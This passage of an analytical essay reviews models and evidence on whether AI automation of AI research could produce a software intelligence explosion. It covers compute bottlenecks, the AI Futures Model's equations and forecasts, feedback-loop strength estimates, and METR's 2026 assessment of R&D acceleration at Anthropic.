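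The last row of the table of changes shows the effect of capping research speed at the initial factor of eight, as a sigma of about 0.75 would with equal weights. Each further doubling would then take longer, because discoveries would get harder while research effort stayed the same. The first year would bring only 1.4 years of progress, and the thirteenth doubling would take longer than a doubling does today. Better research taste and experiments that need less compute, both of which Davidson cites in his replies, would raise that ceiling, but the simulation doesn't represent either separately.

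### The time needed to train each model

Even if research stays fast, a company must train new models to benefit from it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says training a leading model takes about three months. In the median case, eight doublings happen in that time.

Eth and Davidson's answer was to use some efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If software efficiency normally has to double five times for research to go twice as fast, it would now have to double six times, with the extra doubling used to halve the training time, so acceleration would take only about 20% longer. In a very fast explosion, where one doubling would otherwise be enough, it would take two, so the proportional delay would be much larger. When Davidson and Houlden add this effect to their simulation, none of the probabilities changes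 by more than two percentage points.

But this calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually before AI automates research. If automation arrives suddenly, the delay could be much longer. In one of Forethought's examples, an explosion would take five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes sixteen months if the first automated researcher needed a 100-day training run, or ten months if it needed a 30-day run. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first, or researchers find large gains that don't require retraining.

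That is a problem for AI 2027, which allows about nine months. OpenBrain's near-continuous training doesn't solve it, because Forethought's example already assumes continual training, with compute split evenly between training and research. OpenBrain would therefore need short training runs before March 2027, or large gains from post-training and from running its models more efficiently.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a related conclusion mathematically. He shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time, his term for how long one round of the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop. Training time is one likely limit on how short the loop can get, and waiting for experiments could be another.

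Data could also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI beyond human level would have to produce better data than any that exists, but predicts that this would slow an explosion without stopping it. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that "the market economy will find a way". Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that AI needs data to master research in the first place.

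### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI training is from the limits of efficiency by comparing it with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude for the possible improvement.

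They then estimate how much better than human learning an ideal learner could be:

- training on far more data relative to the size of the brain: 10 to 100,000 times
- spending more time on relevant material: 3 to 10 times
- using better teaching material: 3 to 300 times
- escaping the brain's physical constraints: 3 to 100 times
- combining the best of human variation: 3 to 10 times
- using a better learning algorithm: 3 to 30 times
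- coordinating without the limits of language: 3 to 10 times

These factors multiply to between about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They call this uncertainty massive and note that the gains would be much larger than any past improvement in training efficiency.

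Tillman's doubt about the honeybee-sized brain concerns the gain from more data. Without that gain, the other factors still multiply to about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude, so the range for ideal learning changes less than one might expect. But those factors are also guesses, so a general doubt about such estimates would apply to them too.

Nearer limits would affect the two main probabilities differently. If the limits were only six years of progress away, the median case would still make 3.4 years of progress in its first year, but ten years of progress would be impossible.

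### Counting efficiency or new capability

Estimates of r also depend on whether they include gains in capability. Davidson and Houlden estimate an r of 1 to 2 when they count only the gains from running AI more efficiently, before adjusting for fixed compute and later diminishing returns. Those adjustments reduced their estimate that included capability gains from 4 to 1.2, and the same proportional cut would reduce 1 to 2 to about 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for accelerating progress on fixed compute therefore depends on gains in capability.

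The r of about 4 implied by the AI 2027 takeoff forecast comes from guesses about how long people would take to reach new levels of ability, not from measurements of how quickly the compute needed for existing abilities fell. To raise r from 1.2 to 4 by changing only the allowance for better capabilities, Davidson and Houlden would have to treat one doubling of training efficiency as worth nearly seven doublings of the number of AI researchers, instead of two. That high a value might be reasonable if more capable models were much better at choosing experiments, but the evidence for that is the same small survey of research taste.

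Tadepalli objects to any fixed exchange rate between quality and quantity because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord says that a model of efficiency gains describes an "efficiency explosion", and he treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That holds only if the rest of the model is correct, including the supply of experiments.

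Tadepalli's own model separates the two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of inference compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion needs sufficient returns on both, because the remaining human tasks would hold research back if only efficiency improved, and a fixed amount of AI labour would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability did.

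To estimate the returns to efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly research staff growth (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long the tasks that AI can complete half the time would take a skilled person. These horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of their growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

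Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence.

His model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment and training compute, and the possibility that AI develops better research taste than any human. He gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone, which attributes to researchers any gains that came from more chips for experiments. If the extra chips produced even 7% of the efficiency growth, the returns to efficiency on fixed compute would fall below 1.

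## The AI 2027 authors' later model, with experiment compute as an input

Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and count better AI as extra researchers. *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead treats experiment compute as an input that grows over time. The AI 2027 authors released this model in December 2025 through AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, to replace the forecasts published with the scenario. The model also separates coding from research taste, because a shortage of experiments limits coding much more than it limits taste.

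The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's compute. This is an easier standard than AI 2027's superhuman coder because it drops the thirtyfold requirements for speed and number of copies. The new definition of a superhuman AI researcher drops them too, and requires only that the AI match the best human's research taste. A takeoff measured from the automated coder therefore starts at a lower level of ability than in the old forecast.

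### How coding labour and compute produce experiments

The equations here follow a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong copy of the same announcement. The reader had gone through the model with two of its authors.

The model divides coding into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of them and does each more efficiently. The tasks substitute poorly for one another (rho is −2, which means an elasticity of substitution of one third), so the tasks that AI still does badly limit overall coding output.

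Coding labour L then combines with experiment compute K to give X, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = [a (K^0.65)^rho + (1 − a) (L^0.5)^rho]^(1/rho)

K and L both equal 1 today. The power of 0.5 means having 100 times as many coders helps only as much as having coders who work ten times faster. The power of 0.65 means ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

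The median rho is −0.155, which is a sigma of 0.87. Because rho is negative, the authors' formula now has a ceiling, whereas the calculation behind the old 25-fold multiplier implied a formula without one. The ceiling is Lifland's figure of about 15 for unlimited coding labour, which implies a weight on compute (a) of about 0.66. With equal weights, the same rho would give a ceiling of nearly 90.

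The ceiling of 15 is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201. The next table shows how fast research would go, relative to today, if only coding labour grew. For simplicity, it keeps rho at its median and changes the weight on compute to produce each ceiling.

| Coding labour | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 15 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
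| 1,000,000 times | 1.6 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 15 | 201 |

Even a million times the coding labour gives only a fivefold speed-up in the median case.

The old forecast estimated that the superhuman coder would speed up research 5x. As a rough comparison, the formula gives about 3.8x for thirty times as many coders working thirty times faster, so making experiment compute explicit changed the multiplier only modestly.

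More experiment compute raises the ceiling, but less than proportionally. Ten times as much would raise it from 15 to about 67.

### How experiments produce better software

Research effort R is the rate of experiments multiplied by research taste T:

R = T × X

A fixed supply of chips therefore doesn't cap the gain from taste. Software efficiency S then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − beta) × R

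Beta measures how quickly discoveries get harder. At its median value of 0.315, a tenfold improvement in software roughly doubles the effort needed for the next proportional gain. This corresponds to an r of about 3.2, which isn't comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 because theirs counts only the contribution of labour, while R also includes compute and taste.

Effective compute is S multiplied by training compute. Higher effective compute lets AI do more coding tasks and gives it better taste, and both increase research effort, which completes the loop.

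The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best one in a thousand at 3.7. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces the researchers it can outperform, starting with the weakest, so average taste improves slowly at first. Later everyone relies on the AI's taste, which keeps improving.

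| Parameter | Median or default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rho for compute and coding labour | −0.155 | Estimates of how human researchers would fare with much more compute or coding help |
| Speed-up with unlimited coding labour | About 15 | The same kind of estimate |
| Power on experiment compute | 0.65 | Default setting |
| Power on coding labour | 0.5 | Default setting |
| Taste of the best human in a thousand | 3.7 | Mostly surveys |
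| Gain in taste from better software (m) | 0.248 | The spread of human taste, and how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills |
| Beta | 0.315 | A fit to AI progress since the early 2010s |

The model's compute parameters imply that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.6-fold, close to the roughly 2.5-fold suggested by the authors' interviews and surveys. However, the authors acknowledge that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

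### Whether better taste alone could cause an explosion

After AI has automated all of AI research, the authors ask whether progress would accelerate if only taste improved, with no extra coding labour or compute. They call this a taste-only singularity. It happens if m is greater than beta, meaning that taste improves faster than discoveries get harder. Each doubling of research speed then takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of

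2^(beta/m − 1)

At the median values this is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and taste alone does not produce an explosion. In the old takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. The authors now give that forecast's r as 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, both lower than the r of about 4 that its first step implies.

The AI Futures Project reports that taste alone produces accelerating progress in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast. These calculations ignore the ultimate limits of software, but the authors expect those limits to make little difference before superintelligence.

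The median case falls just short of the threshold for an explosion on fixed hardware. After a tenfold improvement in software, research taste is 1.77 times better, but each further gain takes 2.07 times the effort, so progress slows by about 14%. If coding labour is already abundant, a 27% increase in experiment compute would offset the slowdown. Software progress that would slow on fixed hardware could therefore keep its pace or accelerate at a company that was still adding chips.

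### What changed in the forecasts, and why

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the comparable version of the old model. The authors divide the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay | Does it come from compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for how fast AI learns to do longer coding tasks | 1 year | No |
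| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | No |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Partly |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | 1 year | Yes |

Compute therefore accounts for one to two of the five years. The largest change corrected mistakes in how the old model treated AI assistance. In that model, an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software indefinitely, even as discoveries got harder. The speed-up from AI systems less capable than the superhuman coder was also too large, and about half of it came from a bug.

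The new model also lengthens the takeoff, which the authors attribute mostly to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Growth in compute has the opposite effect, because it helps projects that would otherwise stall. It makes very slow takeoffs less likely than in the old forecast, which held hardware fixed.

The model gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as the old forecast's median of about a year. The probability of a taste-only singularity also happens to be 38%, but that is a separate result. The next table covers the longer step from the automated coder to superintelligence.

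| Forecast | Less than one year | Less than three years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's parameters | 26% | 43% | 5 years |
| Lifland's overall view | 30% | 60% | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's overall view | | | 1.5 years |

Overall, the two authors expect much faster progress than the model predicts. Lifland gives two main reasons. First, AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and the model includes none of these effects. Second, companies with abundant AI labour could shift towards research that needs less experiment compute, whereas the model keeps the balance between labour and compute that suits today's research. The second reason is much the same as Davidson's reply to Erdil and Barnett, and is no better supported here. Someone who doubts that such research exists should stay closer to the model's estimate of five years.

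### How sensitive the takeoff is to compute

The reader who summarised the model found that takeoff length depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. But several other parameters could each stretch the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. Two of them concern compute: how much research slows when experiment compute is cut to a tenth, and how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour.

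When takeoff begins also matters, since compute is likely to grow more slowly later on. The authors project that growth in experiment compute will fall from about threefold a year to about twofold by 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then. In the same discussion, the reader changed a parameter for how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks, which should have mainly affected when the automated coder arrives, and noticed that takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than 4.

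To find out why, one of the replies compared two ways of delaying the automated coder.

| Parameter changed | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much easier each doubling of task length becomes | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| How long a doubling of task length takes now | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

The takeoffs were equally long, so the delay itself seems to matter, whatever caused it. According to the reply, slower compute growth is probably the main reason, but a later start also makes coding automation more gradual in the model. The test doesn't separate these two effects.

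Kokotajlo isn't sure that a late takeoff would be slow. By then, companies would have accumulated an enormous amount of compute, and the first AI systems to cross the threshold might use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. The model includes compute growth but may not capture this effect.

A parameter unrelated to experiment compute can have a far larger effect on the date of the automated coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing how much easier each doubling of task length is than the last could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It also criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative, which makes it harder to understand and easier to fit too closely to the data.

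### Objections to the model

One commenter on LessWrong doubted that companies are short of experiment compute. The commenter argued that Anthropic serves millions of customers and is adding data centres, so it could perhaps double its research compute within a year by changing its priorities. Anthropic probably could, but in the model, doubling experiment compute raises research effort by only about 34%.

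The reader who summarised the model also asked why it assigns fixed shares of compute to training, experiments and AI coders when companies could choose the best split. One of the model's developers replied that it is unclear what the best split would mean. A company that wanted the strongest possible model by the end of the year would put all its chips into experiments at first, then switch them all to training. He suggested testing whether moving a chip from AI coders to experiments changes the rate of software progress, which it shouldn't if the company is dividing its chips well. He expected the model to fail this test. If it does, some of the simulated shortage of experiments comes from dividing the chips poorly rather than from having too few.

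In the AXRP interview, Lifland explains how the authors estimated beta. They simulate AI progress from about 2012 or 2015 (he wasn't sure which) and choose the beta that best matches what happened. He considers this better than earlier methods, which borrowed estimates from other fields or relied on crude calculations. The estimate does come from the right field, but it can't show whether discoveries will get harder at the same rate once AI does much of the research. An error in how the model combines past labour and compute would also distort beta.

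The same reader suggested that AI researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute. The model has no separate term for this. If better software has reduced the compute needed per experiment in the past, the fitted value of beta includes some of that benefit. But if automation made those reductions faster, the model could represent that only as better taste. The reader wasn't sure the distinction would matter.

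One commenter raised a more serious objection, which concerns how the model treats taste. The model makes taste depend on effective compute, but the commenter argued that researchers acquire it by seeing the results of experiments, and that it goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste current. If this is right, a shortage of experiments would also slow improvements in taste, so taste, the authors' main way around the compute limit, would help less than they assume.

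There is also little evidence about taste beyond the human range. The reader's rough calculation implied that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would find ideas about fifty times better, and he had no idea whether that was realistic. A reply cited a survey of twelve people, whose answers fit the assumed pattern between the median and the best researchers. The survey supports the formula only within that range, where it needs the least extrapolation.

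### How AI 2027 compares with events

The authors' comparison of their forecasts with events undermines those forecasts less than the five-year shift suggests. They say improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Only 0.6 years of the shift comes from slower-than-expected growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate.

Their estimate of AI's effect on research has fallen further behind the scenario. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up algorithmic progress 1.5-fold in early 2026. In the LessWrong discussion around the start of that year, one of the authors put the median estimate of the current speed-up at 1.1-fold. A speed-up this small is far below any plausible ceiling, so it provides little evidence about a compute bottleneck.

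In December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the same sequence of events as in the scenario, perhaps taking a year or two longer, but he no longer expected one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has there. He said he trusted the model's predictions about takeoff less than its predicted date for the automated coder, and he expected little evidence about takeoff during 2026.

### The forecasts in 2026

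The AI 2027 authors moved their dates earlier again in their update for the first quarter of 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update put the current doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with one author's median of 5.5 months in the earlier discussion. That change concerns the trend in AI's abilities and is not evidence that experiment compute limits research less than the authors had thought.

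Lifland recorded his AXRP interview around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, months before it appeared in August 2026, so the forecasts he gives for the automated coder, 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for himself, predate those in the update. He said Kokotajlo saw about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2027, and gave his own median date for superintelligence as about 2036.

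Lifland's median estimate for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence was still two years, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more. He estimated a median of about 1.25 years from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at practically every cognitive task. The gap between his median dates for those two milestones is longer, at three years, because both distributions have long tails.

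Compute is one reason for the long tails. Lifland expects growth in both compute and research staff to slow considerably in the 2030s, so if AI hasn't automated research by then, further advances will take longer. He would forecast significantly earlier dates if present growth could continue.

In the interview, Lifland still expected that if a very fast explosion occurs, it will come mostly from research taste. He called how quickly AI gains taste the most important quantity for predicting such an explosion, and said that essentially no public research had studied it. *TasteVal* is an early attempt to measure taste, though only in very small experiments.

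## How strong the feedback was in 2026

By November 2026, there were two estimates relevant to takeoff, although Kokotajlo had expected to learn little about it that year. Economists estimated that the feedback from better AI into AI research was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress in improving its models had roughly doubled in speed. Both estimates can be right, because weak feedback can still speed up progress a good deal while a company is adding staff and chips.

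### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster while outside inputs, such as human researchers and compute, stay constant. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They state the condition as a sum of elasticities, which rearranges to a product of three terms:

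r × p × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research, p is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI capability goes up by one unit, and c is the number of units that capability gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). Their product is the strength of the loop. Discoveries become harder as efficiency rises, so keeping up the pace takes more research effort. At a strength of 0.5, a gain in efficiency supplies only half of that extra effort.

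When sigma is below 1, scarce experiment compute weakens the loop by lowering p, so a loop whose strength starts above 1 can later fall below it. The table shows when a loop that starts at 1.5 falls to 1, assuming equal weights on labour and compute and a fixed supply of chips.

| Sigma | Growth in research labour by then | Growth in research effort by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
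| 0.70 | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold | 18-fold |
| 1 | Never falls | No limit |

At the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, the acceleration would end once research effort had doubled. Experiments that needed less compute, or better research taste, would delay this.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a wider loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more chips and data. That could relieve a shortage of compute, but it depends on building hardware, so it can't keep a software-only intelligence explosion going.

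### Why the estimated loop falls short

The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method of combining benchmarks. The calibration sets r to 1 and c to 6.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, one more point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

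Working from the speed-ups that AI engineers have reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9% since coding agents came out. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

If algorithmic efficiency doubles, research has to become twice as productive for the next doubling to take as long as the last. The extra 4.5 points make it only about 1.5 times as productive, so the next doubling takes about a third longer, assuming additional researchers don't slow one another down.

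The 9% is the least reliable number here because it is based on engineers' own reports, which may overstate their gains. If engineers who report working nine times as fast actually work three times as fast, the gain per point is half as large and the loop's strength is 0.3. The reports also cover only engineering, which is one part of research.

The value of r is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, r would be 1. If inputs tripled but efficiency rose tenfold, as in Ho's 2026 guess, r would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, r would be 0.37, the threshold would be about 42% and the loop's strength would be 0.2. Published estimates of algorithmic progress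 cover this whole range, so the choice of estimate can change the conclusion even if the evidence about AI's usefulness stays the same.

This calculation keeps c at 6.5. If c is instead fitted to the past growth of the index, faster algorithmic progress implies that each efficiency gain added fewer points. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the two thresholds would then be about 11% and 31%, and the estimated 9% would be slightly below even the 11% threshold for the tenfold rate.

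Cunningham and colleagues describe the uncertainty in both their data and their model as vast. They think the gain per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and that power, capital or slow economic growth may limit how fast compute grows in future. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising benchmarks for AI research, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. AI might improve quickly at some kinds of algorithmic optimisation but remain poor at others, which would slow the feedback loop.

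### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measures the overall pace of progress instead of estimating it from engineers' reports. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

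The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

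METR's overall judgement is a little less precise than the fitted number. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or 3x. Chan and Huamani report that METR's team disagreed about parts of this.

The fitted number also depends on METR's analysis choices, and Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean the original calculation understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the lower figure misleading.

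METR's figure also depends heavily on the newest models. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Because the trend covers only twelve months, a few strong models at the end can steepen it.

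METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because its index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and more automation could speed up research again.

The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long-running agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. He considers coding by agents more relevant to a feedback loop. But choosing experiments is not a well-specified task, and neither index tests research taste in the way AI 2027's later multipliers require.

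### How METR separated AI's help from compute

Anthropic's training compute was growing both before and after October 2025. Steady growth would have contributed about the same amount in both periods, so compute could explain a steeper trend only if its growth had sped up. METR had access to the company's training compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

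A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and accounted for half of the progress, it would have had to grow about 91-fold a year to double the overall rate of progress by itself.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. AI's share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

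Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

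METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it, so the redacted argument was itself unsettled. The assessment and the economists' calibration also aren't fully independent, since Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

### From a doubled pace to the strength of the loop

A loop weaker than 1 can't keep accelerating progress on fixed inputs, but it amplifies the progress that comes from growing inputs. With a strength of 0.5, every gain brings a further gain half as large, which brings another a quarter as large as the original, and so on, until the total is twice the original gain. In general, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s), as long as s stays constant and below 1.

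In METR's figures, progress runs at twice the old pace, and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, progress would therefore run at 1.2 times the old pace. This means AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4 in this formula.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures. The last column gives an estimate of how much AI speeds up software progress alone, assuming that training compute accounted for half of the old pace of progress and still contributes the same amount.

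| METR's figure | Pace relative to the past | Pace without AI's help | Loop strength | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the judgement | 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Main judgement | 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| High end of the judgement | 3 | 1.4 | 0.53 | 2.8 |

In every row, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and the main judgement puts it somewhat below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6. But the formula assumes that the feedback has had time to build up. If AI's help is recent, its full effect may not yet show in Anthropic's progress, in which case the feedback would be stronger than these estimates. The 80% is also a guess, and applying it to every row is a simplification.

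By this estimate AI roughly doubles the speed of software progress, which falls between the multipliers *AI 2027* gives of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027. The figure would be higher if faster progress has already used up some of the easier discoveries. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi considers Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

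### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's published estimates moved towards METR's during the autumn. In its August Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the version METR read in private was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

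In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes. These numbers come from one company's data and partly from the same index, so their agreement with METR's result does not independently confirm it.

Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Thezvi quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

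The index measures Claude's share of research work, not the speed of research, so it could reach 100% while AI researchers were waiting for chips. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The gain could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude takes on tasks that nobody was waiting for. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

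Staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

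Reported gains elsewhere are smaller. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median self-reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR sees reasons to doubt even that.

Code output provides another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, eight times as much code doubles output. With an elasticity of 0.7, output rises only about 1.7-fold, and no amount of code could raise it more than 2.6-fold.

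OpenAI has stated that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. The growth shows that OpenAI considers AI labour worth running on chips that it could have used for experiments. Without the final share, though, we can't tell how much compute experiments lost. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect them, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would take half of the research compute.

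### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current strength of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, well below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6, even though his essay's chart of the loop's strength cites their model.

If both use the same model, their results must differ because their inputs do. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, Naam's range would mean that each point on the capability index raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, rather than 9%. He cites OpenAI's data as evidence of a weak loop and argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks or forecasts imply. Both arguments suggest a small gain per index point. Slow algorithmic progress could produce almost the same result. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the loop's strength is about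 0.2 even if each index point adds 9%.

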